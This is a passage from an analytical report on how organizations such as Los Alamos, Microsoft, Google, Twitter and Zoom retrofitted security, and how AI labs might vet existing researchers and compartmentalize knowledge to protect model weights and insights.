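The falsified records are hard to explain by geography, but Gusterson's remedy was sound, and Los Alamos was already adopting it. After disks went missing in late 2003, the laboratory moved data to secure networks and cut its classified disks and drives from over 80,000 to about 35,000. It destroyed another 15,000 during the stand-down and put the rest in 20 libraries run by specialists. So the larger reduction came while the laboratory was working normally, although the first disks removed were probably the easiest to do without.

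### Morale and departures

Nanos called his scientists "cowboys and buttheads," and many of them never forgave him. Relations had been poor since at least 2000, when federal agents gave weapons scientists polygraph tests over the earlier missing disks. When Nanos announced his resignation in May 2005, many staff applauded the news on a blog, according to Physics Today's *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (2005).

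Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist who had been at the laboratory for 32 years, was one of Nanos's leading critics. In *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, Holian (2005) argued that the stand-down had made people less safe. The rate of injuries needing medical care was 2.0 per 100 person-years for January to June 2004 and 2.5 for January to September, which implies a rate of about 3.5 for July to September if working hours stayed steady. Holian suspected that stress and rushed deadlines caused the increase. Staff may also have reported small injuries they would previously have ignored, since Nanos had just shut the laboratory down over safety.

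It is harder to show that the stand-down drove people away. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) names an engineer who retired immediately after a staff meeting with Nanos in July 2004 because he feared for his pension, and reports that Holian had also decided to retire. The student newspaper Daily Nexus reported that 178 people had retired that fiscal year by mid-2005 and that 298 more retirements were pending. If all the pending retirements went through, retirements would rise from 3.1 percent of the workforce to roughly 6 percent.

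But the Energy Department had decided in 2003 to open the laboratory's management contract to competition, and a laboratory spokesman said that people were worried about their pensions. The stand-down and the competition overlapped, so the retirement figures can't separate their effects. The feared exodus may not have happened. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) reports that about 95 percent of employees responded to job offers from the new managers. Retirement totals also wouldn't show the loss of a few people whose knowledge nobody else had. Such a loss would matter a great deal to an AI lab, whose researchers can find work at a competitor far more easily than a warhead designer can.

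### Tightening with and without a stop

The NSA tightened access while it kept operating, and could declare a measure complete without anyone checking. At Los Alamos, an activity stayed closed until reviewers outside the team approved it. This gave every manager a strong reason to finish the work, which OPM's system owners lacked. The shutdown also cost at least $121 million and considerably damaged trust.

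Stopping work at Los Alamos did not permanently solve its security problem. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The NSA's problems also persisted, so neither case is a clear success. The two efforts also had different aims, since much of the work at Los Alamos went into preventing accidents.

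An organization could also stop only part of its work. Before the 2004 incidents, NNSA's site manager had discussed closing individual facilities one at a time to improve safety, but the laboratory never agreed to a plan. That July, the Energy Department told its other sites to stop only their work with the most sensitive classified disks until they had counted and secured them all. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, at a reported total cost of $13.2 million. Their job was much smaller because some had few disks and none had to review the rest of their work. But it was similar to what an AI lab would need to do first, which is to find every copy of its weights and decide who may open each one.

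## Case histories of Microsoft, Google, Twitter and Zoom

Large technology companies resemble AI labs more closely than the NSA or a weapons laboratory does. They compete with AI labs for engineers, and their executives can reassign thousands of people without legislative approval. Microsoft, Google, Twitter and Zoom all grew faster than their security did, and each came under heavy pressure to improve it after outsiders exposed weaknesses.

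### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2000 and 2001, malicious programs such as "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda spread rapidly among Windows computers. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* cites these attacks as the reason Bill Gates, then the company's chief software architect, sent a memo to every employee on January 15, 2002. Gates made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and told staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted.

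Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it had a better chance of success than the others, partly because it came from top management. Engineers had also helped prepare for it. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls briefing Gates for two hours in December 2001 and giving him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*.

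Microsoft then paused Windows development. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 programmers would spend February on security training. That July, Gates told customers that the pause had involved 8,500 engineers, who also searched the existing code for flaws. It had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million.

The next server version, Windows Server 2003, had 24 serious security bulletins by Microsoft's count, against 62 for Windows 2000 over a comparable period after release. On the desktop, Windows Vista had 66 publicly known flaws in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP. Such totals depend on how hard people look, but interest in Windows flaws was growing in those years, so the drop is probably real. Serious attacks continued, however. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the review had missed and that was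 also present in Windows Server 2003.

### A signing key that stayed valid

Twenty-one years after the memo, attackers read the email of senior American officials with a key that Microsoft had meant to retire. The best account of what went wrong is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major breaches.

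When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that other services accept as proof of identity. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge a token for any user. Companies limit this danger by rotating keys, which means regularly replacing them and refusing the old ones.

Microsoft designed its consumer login system more than 20 years ago, and staff rotated its keys by hand. The company had automated rotation in its newer system for business customers and planned to do the same for consumers. Before doing so, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage was linked to the manual process. A key from 2016 that was due for retirement in March 2021 therefore stayed valid. No automatic alert warned the responsible teams about old keys.

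In May 2023, a group tied to the Chinese government used the 2016 key to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer email. But Microsoft had given customers a single place to look up both consumer and business keys, without properly updating the code that told the two apart. The attackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department detected the intrusion with a log available only with a premium license.

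The old key caused no visible trouble for two years, much like the AI researchers' storage link that somebody at Microsoft extended to 2051. Another outage, by contrast, would have angered customers the same day. Engineers had to finish the automation before they could rotate keys safely, and they also had features to deliver.

The Board advised Microsoft to consider holding back new features across its cloud products until it had made substantial security improvements. It concluded that the company had drifted from Gates's memo. It also found that nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the key.

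### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second large retrofit, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), in November 2023. Late that month, Russian intelligence hackers guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant (a separate compartment of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings), then used an old test application to reach executives' email. Nobody still needed the account or the application, which helps explain why so much of SFI consists of deleting what is no longer used.

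In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella made security Microsoft's top priority. The company's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says Microsoft assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, when it had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers. Microsoft also tied senior leaders' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review.

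By April 2025, those engineers had put in 11 months of work, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 person-years, or 22 times the labor of the 2002 stoppage. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that labor would cost roughly $6 billion. The extra cost was probably lower, since some of the engineers must have been doing security work already.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was the largest security project in history, because the company kept developing its main products throughout. SFI took far more person-years than Microsoft's 2002 security effort, but Thurrott is right that customers and managers gave up less for it.

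| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused tenants removed, running total | 5.75 million | 6.3 million | About 6.9 million | Not given |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | Not given | 83,000 more | 1.4 million in total |
| Staff logins that resist phishing | Not given | 92% | 99.6% | 99.97% |
| Business login tokens checked by standard code | 73% | 90% | 94% | Not given |
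| Objectives at their target | Not given | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | Not given | 5 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | Not given | 11 of 28 | 12 of 28 | 12 |

The latest figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft removed most of its unused tenants in the first year, since few people object to removing abandoned test systems. Login protection also spread quickly, although the figures are not directly comparable because Microsoft counted accounts in one report and combinations of user and device in the later ones. If there were 500,000 such combinations, 99.97 percent coverage would leave 150 unprotected.

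Changes to systems already in use went more slowly. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that its program to reduce highly privileged applications was 78 percent complete. About 1.1 million cloud resources had a new network boundary in "learning mode", which records traffic without blocking it, and about 500,000 had it in enforced mode. By July 2026, 32 months after the announcement, Microsoft had met its targets for three objectives. If there were still 28 objectives in total, ten had not yet reached the company's own grade of "significant progress".

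Microsoft's most urgent repair was to automate the rotation of its token-signing keys. It finished by September 2024, about 15 months after it discovered the theft and three and a half years after the 2016 key was due to retire. It then started moving the signing services onto confidential computing hardware, and by November 2025 it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign business tokens.

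Microsoft assesses its own progress in these reports, mostly by counting controls. Robert Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort" at Microsoft to eliminate technical debt. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, before they had published any follow-up.

### Google moves its staff off the trusted network

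After the 2023 theft, Google's analysts linked Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, to at least one entity tied to the group behind the theft. The Aurora attackers had looked for the source code of login systems and for the engineers who wrote it.

Google responded by rebuilding its identity system. Wherever it could, it began recording every token it issued, so that it could reject a forged token even if its signature was valid. It also automated key rotation. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that all the other major cloud companies had worked to address this threat after Aurora, while Microsoft had not sufficiently prioritized rebuilding its old systems.

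Google also stopped trusting its own office network. On the old network, a computer inside the building could connect directly to company servers, so an intruder who took over one laptop could try to break into all of them. Under the replacement, BeyondCorp, a laptop reaches a server only through a gateway that checks both the person and the device. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the system to 2010. BeyondCorp is an early zero-trust design, the kind the White House later required federal agencies to adopt.

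*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google migrated without stopping people's work. The team considered blocking servers on the old network one by one, but thought this would be hard to coordinate and likely to interrupt work. Instead, it built a new network in its final form and moved devices onto it. This reversed the enclave approach, because the sensitive servers stayed where they were and the staff moved to a network with no special privileges.

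The migration went roughly as follows:

1. Engineers put a digital certificate on every work device and let a central server decide which network each device joined. At first the server only copied the old assignments. The team compared its decisions with the existing ones and switched it on when few differences remained.
2. They sampled traffic at the company's routers to find programs that would fail on the new network.
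3. They ran a simulator on employees' computers. It recorded each connection that the new network would have blocked, while the computer went on working as before. In a second mode it did block them, and the team could turn that off much faster than it could change the network.
4. An automatic process moved the devices whose traffic would pass. It moved more than half of them within a year.
5. After fixing the most widely used programs, the team reversed the default. It moved everyone, site by site, with exceptions for people whose jobs still depended on unfixed programs.

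The project took much longer than the year in step 4. The certificate-based network took years to deploy fully, and it took several more before the central server could use Google's device inventory to set different levels of access. Seven years after the start, Peck and colleagues were still writing about a "long tail" of difficult programs.

Shared file servers were among the hardest cases. Many Google employees kept their home folders on them, but connections to the servers lacked strong encryption and authentication, so Google ran a major project to move those folders to local disks with cloud backup. Some engineering design programs relied so heavily on file shares that they needed special solutions. An AI lab's shared checkpoint folder would pose much the same problem, but with far larger files.

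Google allowed temporary exceptions for essential services, but only if the service had a concrete plan for a compliant replacement. This was stricter than OPM's practice of letting unauthorized systems keep running, but the team still had to diagnose and repair each difficult program separately.

A lab could use simulated enforcement before it adopts default-deny egress, which blocks all outgoing network traffic except what the lab has allowed. A month of recording would reveal most of the training jobs and package downloads that the block would break. Like permission logs, the recording would miss connections that people need only once a year. Google's simulator also didn't stop unmigrated users from creating new programs that broke the rules, which is one reason the team eventually moved everyone by default.

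Google published no total cost, but by Peck and colleagues' rough estimate, the time remote workers saved by no longer having to connect through a virtual private network easily outweighed it. In 2018 Google, which then had more than 85,000 employees, said it had confirmed no takeovers of their work accounts since it began requiring physical login keys in early 2017. This is unusually good evidence because it counts takeovers instead of installed controls, though it covers only those Google knew about.

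By policy, most of Google's heavily used programs already ran in a web browser, and the gateway handled browser traffic easily. Labs only partly share this advantage. A lab could probably move its documents, chat and code review at a similar pace, but training jobs that exchange huge files at full speed look more like Google's less-used programs, which were harder to move.

### Twitter under a regulator's order

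For more than a decade, Twitter had a legal duty to improve its security. Hackers gained control of its systems at least twice in 2009, when almost every employee had administrative powers. Senator Markey's *Letter to federal regulators on Twitter whistleblower allegations* recounts the settlement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved by five votes to none. The resulting 2011 order required Twitter to have a comprehensive security program and barred it from misleading users about security.

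In July 2020, a teenager and some accomplices tricked Twitter employees over the phone and took over the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and other celebrities. Twitter then hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker and former government research official, to run its security. The company dismissed him in January 2022, and that July he filed a disclosure with federal authorities.

Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees, including all its engineers, had excessive access to "production", the live service and its user data, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*. He also said that more than half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software, according to Security Magazine's *Twitter lacks cybersecurity and data privacy best practices, says ex-security chief*. If he was right about access, Twitter had made limited progress on the problem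 that led to the 2011 order.

According to Zatko, Twitter's engineers needed production access because the company lacked a proper separate test environment and tried out new software on the live service. Withdrawing that access would have stopped development unless Twitter had first built a realistic test system and moved thousands of engineers' work to it.

Twitter called Zatko's disclosure "a false narrative" full of inaccuracies and said it had dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership. It told CNN that only engineering and product staff could access production systems, and only with a specific business reason. It also said that automatic checks blocked laptops with outdated software and that code had to pass review before it went live.

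Twitter's reply contradicts Zatko less than it seems to. Engineering and product staff could easily make up half the company, and the two sides mainly disagreed about whether the staff's access was excessive. Twitter also cited its checks on laptops, but Zatko's complaint was about servers. Still, Zatko had reason to resent Twitter and may have been biased, and outsiders never got to count the permissions.

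The FTC had already acted on a different breach of its 2011 order. Its *Stipulated Order* (2022), issued that May, required Twitter to pay $150 million to settle claims that it had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses people had supplied for account security. The penalty came 11 years after the original order and didn't concern production access. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut most of its staff, so nobody can know how the original retrofit would have turned out.

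### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom's security debt became apparent in about a month. The company had designed its video calls for businesses with their own technical staff. When the pandemic closed offices and schools, daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers broke into school lessons, and reporters found that calls were not end-to-end encrypted, although Zoom had advertised that they were. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants have the keys, so the company can't listen.

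On April 1, 2020, Zoom's founder and chief executive, Eric Yuan, stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved all engineers to security, safety and privacy. Two days later, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported further problems. Zoom sometimes sent meeting keys through servers in China even when no participant was there. Its encryption also turned identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, the same weakness that TEE.fail later exploited in server memory.

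Zoom changed its default settings first. Within days, it turned on passwords and waiting rooms for most free users, which made it much harder for strangers to join. By May 30, it had moved every account to stronger encryption. It could do this quickly because it controlled both the servers and the app, and could refuse calls from old versions. At the end of the 90 days, Yuan reported more than 100 new features for safety, security and privacy.

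Zoom took almost seven months to release end-to-end encryption. It bought Keybase, a small encryption company, in May, published a design later that month and released a first version in October. Zoom's servers had always been able to decrypt calls, and features such as cloud recording and live transcription depended on this. People who chose end-to-end encryption lost those features, so Zoom made the encryption optional. Zoom also missed the 90-day deadline for a promised report on government requests for data.

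Zoom didn't publish the cost of the freeze. Its revenue from May to July 2020 was $664 million, more than four times what it was a year earlier, so the freeze evidently didn't drive customers away. But millions of people needed video calls that spring whether or not Zoom added features. An AI lab that stopped improving its models for 90 days during a close race couldn't count on the same demand.

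In November 2020, the FTC alleged that Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016, and required the company to set up a security program with regular outside assessments. Zoom still had serious flaws in 2022, when the researcher Patrick Wardle showed that its Mac updater could give an attacker full control of a computer. Zoom's first fix for this was incomplete.

### Orders, freezes, tools and relapse

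These companies are a biased sample because firms publish progress reports and engineering papers about retrofits that went well, while stalled retrofits usually stay private until something exposes them. A theft revealed that Microsoft had stopped rotating keys, and an executive whom Twitter had dismissed told outsiders about its production access. Other companies may have done everything Google did and given up after four years. The published timelines therefore probably make retrofits look faster than they normally are.

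| Retrofit | Order from the top | Work on features | Tools or defaults that helped | Relapse or later trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Gates's memo | Windows stopped for about two months | Training, then standard development checks | Key rotation stopped in 2021 |
| Google, from 2010 | Support from top management, with a director in charge | Continued | Gateway, simulator, automatic moves | None made public |
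| Microsoft, from 2023 | Nadella's order, tied to pay | Continued | Ready-made templates and standard login code | Unused systems can build up again |
| Twitter, from 2011 | A regulator's order | Continued | None that Zatko thought adequate | Broad access alleged again in 2022 |
| Zoom, 2020 | Yuan's order | Stopped for 90 days | Passwords and waiting rooms on by default | Serious updater flaw in 2022 |

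In every case that went reasonably well, the order to improve security came from the top, which helps because only a chief executive can tell a product team that missing its launch date is acceptable. But failed retrofits often begin with such orders too, and they are rarely written up. Twitter's case suggests that a legal order is a weak substitute when managers can satisfy an assessor without changing how engineers work.

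The two freezes produced results within weeks on jobs that many people could do at once, such as training, searching code and changing default settings. They helped much less with work that had to happen in sequence. Zoom's engineers couldn't ship end-to-end encryption before they had a design, and Google couldn't assign devices to networks by certificate before the certificates were in place. A freeze also temporarily ends the competition for engineers, but for an architectural change that takes years, a lab would have to keep some people on it long after the freeze had ended. Since those freezes, Anthropic has also redirected engineers to security.

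Tools probably had more effect on the long projects than the orders did. Microsoft found that developers tend to work around security rules that slow them down. Its platform teams therefore built "paved paths", ready-made ways of doing common jobs that are meant to be safer and quicker, and later made some of them compulsory. By September 2024, 85 percent of the pipelines that build its commercial cloud software used central templates. Google's gateway similarly made it easier for employees to open company programs from home.

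Some security measures can't be made convenient. A paved path can give researchers a fast, approved way to run a model, but no template will make SL5's isolated network easy to work on. Labs should expect paved paths to work well up to about SL3 and less well for the measures that RAND's experts thought most disruptive.

Relapse is the hardest of the four to judge because it can take decades. Microsoft has required secure development checks for all its products since 2004, and they seem to have reduced flaws in new code. But they didn't prevent a team from ending key rotation, a change in how Microsoft ran an old service. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* calls the remaining problem "getting green vs. staying green" and warns that security debt can rebuild unnoticed after a clean-up.

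Microsoft's main defense is to check new systems as people create them. Its tools record about 80 percent of software assets at creation and find the rest within 24 hours. New test tenants have strict time limits. The company still expects that many of its standards will never reach 100 percent, because the systems they cover keep changing.

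## Vetting researchers who are already employed

A company can't remove a researcher's knowledge the way it can delete an abandoned test account. A job applicant who fails a background check leaves without having learned much, but an employee who fails the same check after three years may understand how the lab trains its best model, and will remember it after losing access to the code.

Employees also have more power to refuse. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where courts won't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher who resents questions about his family can move to a rival that doesn't ask them. If only four people understand a piece of the training software, managers will probably exempt all four. Some staff would refuse on principle, and others because they expect to fail over debts, drug use or relatives in China that nobody asked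 about when they joined.

Forcing researchers out can also make a leak worse. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of Communist ties. The government kept him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program. An AI lab that dismissed a researcher it had doubts about would take a similar risk, and it could not delay the researcher's departure.

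### Where the researchers come from

The Economist sampled 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. Among authors at American institutions, about 35 percent had a first degree from China, and about the same share had one from the United States. In 2019 the shares were 27 percent for China and 31 percent for the United States, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

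Conference authors include many academics, and frontier labs publish less than they used to. The Economist also looked at 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

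These figures mostly record where people studied, and many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents. No lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. The nearest substitute is the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which found that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities.

The US government gives security clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, and a company needs a federal agency to sponsor it before its staff can get them. In early 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most federal background investigations, reported an average of about eight months for the fastest 90 percent of top secret cases. Suppose a lab has 200 people on its most sensitive work and a third are not citizens. If it found a sponsor and applied for everyone eligible on the same day, 133 people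 would wait about eight months and 67 would have no ordinary route to a clearance. The lab could let them all keep working in the meantime, but then the vetting would protect very little until it was finished.

### What an employer may ask and do

A lab can vet its employees without government clearances, within legal limits. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports, covers current employees as well as applicants. An employer who buys a background report from an outside firm must first tell the person in writing and get permission. Before dismissing or demoting anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy.

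California's version also requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, in testimony quoted by Just Security. A company doesn't want to show a suspected agent its counterintelligence assessment of him. Both laws relax their notice rules when an employer is investigating suspected misconduct, so the hardest case is screening people whom nobody suspects, which a retrofit requires.

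Discrimination law limits what a lab can do with the results. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from hiring or firing by citizenship status, though it protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and some permanent residents. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, including in assignments, so a lab that moved all its Chinese-born staff off sensitive projects would risk a lawsuit. Both laws make exceptions for restrictions that the government requires, but Title VII's exception covers only those that concern national security. A lab acting on its own judgment can't use these exceptions, so it may be safer legally if the government orders the vetting.

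Export law, by contrast, can require a company to treat employees differently based on nationality. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Each license application covers one employee, and the company must keep that employee away from the controlled work until the government decides. According to Just Security, nationals of some partner countries qualify for exceptions, but Chinese nationals do not, and the policy is to deny them licenses for military technology. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under these rules, so an engineer with a green card can receive controlled technology without a license.

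The nuclear power industry shows that private companies can vet ordinary staff closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to approve everyone who enters a protected area without an escort. The operator checks each person's identity, work history, credit and criminal record, talks to their references, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for worrying behavior, and the operator repeats some of the checks every few years. Anyone who doesn't consent doesn't get in. Workers can appeal a denial, and they don't have to be citizens.

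AI labs can't simply adopt this system. Federal law gives plant operators access to FBI criminal records, and it binds every plant, so a worker who refuses gains nothing by moving to a competitor. Even with those advantages, the Commission largely avoided vetting existing workers retroactively. When it introduced the rule in 1991, it required no further evaluation of workers who had already had uninterrupted access for at least 180 days, only that supervisors keep observing them.

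### NASA v. Nelson

The closest precedent for vetting long-serving scientists comes from JPL, Qian's old laboratory. NASA owns JPL, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs all its staff. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the US Supreme Court described these contract employees' duties as functionally equivalent to those of civil servants. Unlike civil servants, though, JPL's staff did not have to pass a standard background check.

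After the 9/11 Commission recommended uniform identification standards, President Bush ordered them in 2004. The Commerce Department then extended background checks to contractors with long-term access to federal sites. JPL told its staff that anyone who didn't complete the check would lose access to the laboratory and face termination, according to Proskauer's *NASA v. Nelson, 562 U.S. ___, 131 S. Ct. 746 (2011)* (2011). Twenty-eight employees sued in 2007. Many had worked there for decades, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Nasa v. Nelson*, and the Federalist Society notes that they had no security clearances and did no classified or military work.

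They argued that the check violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private. One form had questions about illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counseling for it. On another, landlords, former employers and other references could report anything adverse about the employee's honesty, finances or mental stability.

A district judge refused to stop the checks, but a federal appeals court halted them in the autumn of 2007, just before JPL's deadline. In 2009, the full appeals court refused the government's request to rehear the case, and the government went to the Supreme Court. In January 2011, all eight justices who took part ruled for NASA. Justice Alito, who wrote the opinion, assumed without deciding that a right to informational privacy exists. He found the questions reasonable for an employer to ask, and relied on a federal privacy law that restricts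 disclosure of the answers. The government did not have to show that its questions were "necessary" or the least intrusive available, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules NASA background checks are constitutional* (2011). Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that there is no right to informational privacy.

NASA won completely, but 28 people had delayed its vetting for more than three years. An AI lab with good lawyers may have more to fear from delay than from losing in court. The ruling helps private labs only indirectly, because the federal Constitution restrains the government and most of the labs' disputes would arise under employment law. California's constitution also protects privacy against private employers. NASA's questions were fairly mild, and a court might react differently to questions about an employee's relatives, partners and foreign bank accounts.

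The justices were confident that the answers would be protected, but within a few years attackers stole OPM's background-investigation files. A researcher with family in an authoritarian country could reasonably worry more about someone stealing their vetting file than about what the lab thinks of its contents.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fully lawful screen has an arithmetic problem. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, imagined giving lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. The council assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported. The examiner can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

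| Result | Strict setting, to catch most spies | Lenient setting, to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Under the strict setting, investigators have 1,606 suspects, and about 199 of every 200 are innocent. Under the lenient one, they have a manageable 41, but most of the spies are back at work with a clean result. The cause is the rarity of spies. If a fraction *p* of employees are spies, the test catches a fraction *s* of them, and it wrongly fails a fraction *f* of loyal staff, then the chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

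*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16 under the strict setting. For a failed test to mean at least a 50 percent chance of spying, the test could wrongly fail no more than about 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, instead of 1,598. If the second result were independent of the first, retesting everyone who failed would narrow the group to about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees. But whatever made a loyal employee fail once, such as anxiety, will often make them fail again.

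The same arithmetic applies to checks on foreign contacts. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff and 15 percent have studied in China, as in the GPT-5 list. A rule that flagged Chinese degrees would pick out 300 people, nearly all of them loyal, and would miss any spy who had studied elsewhere. A background investigation should do better because it can weigh many facts, but nobody has published an error rate for it to use in the formula.

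The Energy Department began screening staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories with polygraphs in 1999. The Council concluded that the tests weren't accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. In 2003 the department proposed cutting the number of people subject to mandatory testing from as many as 20,000 to about 4,500, and in 2006 it stopped routinely testing employees without a specific cause, though it kept some random tests. An AI lab couldn't run such a program, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving employees polygraphs, with exceptions such as the investigation of a particular theft.

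Passing a screen is also weak evidence of loyalty. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow, and Snowden held a top secret clearance. People can change after they join, too. Anthropic warned in its 2026 filing with securities regulators that state-backed actors could pressure existing staff, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

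### An arrest and an export order

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff over the previous year in response to foreign spying. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced a criminal charge against one of the company's engineers, who has not been convicted (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had found the recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company said it had no sign that the engineer took model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

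It isn't clear what stricter vetting would have found. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He also had a green card, so the deemed-export rules would not have restricted him.

The US government had already shown how quickly it could cut off foreign staff. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order included the company's own foreign employees. The order was a response to concern that users could get around the models' safeguards, not to spying by staff. Anthropic couldn't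 separate its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers that day. Its foreign employees lost access too, according to Just Security.

Two weeks later, a second letter dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees," as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The letter included no such exemption for Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, so the order had applied to these employees for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

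The legal basis was shaky. Commerce had previously tried to control model weights but never a model itself, according to Mayer Brown, and in three earlier opinions it had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Still, a lab that receives such a letter on a Friday evening has to obey it before challenging it. The lab may have to shut everyone out unless it already knows which employees count as foreign persons and which tools give them access to each model.

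Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would drive many Chinese-born researchers home (Fortune, 2026). Past behavior suggests a smaller effect. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, after visa restrictions and a series of failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Those data predate the order, however, and a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab.

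Suspicion may do more harm by discouraging people from coming. The Economist found that 68 percent of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China by 2025, up from about a third in 2019. Better jobs in China explain part of that change, so vetting is unlikely to have caused all of it, and changing vetting alone would be unlikely to reverse it.

A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had directed defense, energy and intelligence agencies to offer willing AI companies help with security, including personnel vetting. The government could keep the sensitive file and send the lab only a recommendation, which would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. But the employee would have little chance to correct mistakes in the file, and the polygraph example suggests there would be many.

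### Dividing up what people know

A lab that can't be sure whom to trust can limit how much each person knows. OpenAI calls its version "tenting." While the company was developing the model later released as o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's tent before discussing the work in shared offices, according to the same 2025 Financial Times report. Constantin also describes turnstiles around some of OpenAI's work areas.

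Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat such compartments as the main way to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. The 20 experts they consulted ranked human spying and careless talk above technical attacks as threats. The paper's insight security levels (ISLs) match RAND's scale for model weights.

| Level | How the lab divides its knowledge | Added demands on staff |
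|---|---|---|
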